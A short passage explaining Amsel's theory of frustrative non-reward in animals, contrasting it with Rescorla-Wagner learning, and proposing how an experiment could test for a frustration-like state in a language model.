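In Amsel's theory, the animal must expect a reward, and the missing reward must cause an aversive state. This state makes the next behaviour more vigorous, and animals will learn to escape from places where it occurs. Signals that precede a missing reward begin to produce a milder form of the state in advance. At first this anticipation disrupts the animal's approach to the goal, but if rewards still come on some trials, the animal learns to keep going despite it. Amsel used this to explain why animals rewarded only occasionally persist for longer when the rewards stop.

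A prediction error alone is not enough for any of this. When an expected reward does not arrive, a Rescorla-Wagner learner only lowers one estimate. It has no aversive state that could carry over to a different task, and it avoids signals of disappointment only by choosing actions with higher estimates.

To look for a state like frustration in a language model, researchers would have to compare how it behaves when a low score follows a run of high scores and when the same score follows a run of equally low ones. Amsel's theory predicts that only the drop should change how the model approaches the next, unrelated task, and that the model should give up some reward to avoid signals that preceded such drops. Angry or discouraged wording would be poor evidence, and even changes in effort could come from imitating a frustrated person, so the experiment would need a version in which the text portrays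 someone who stays calm.
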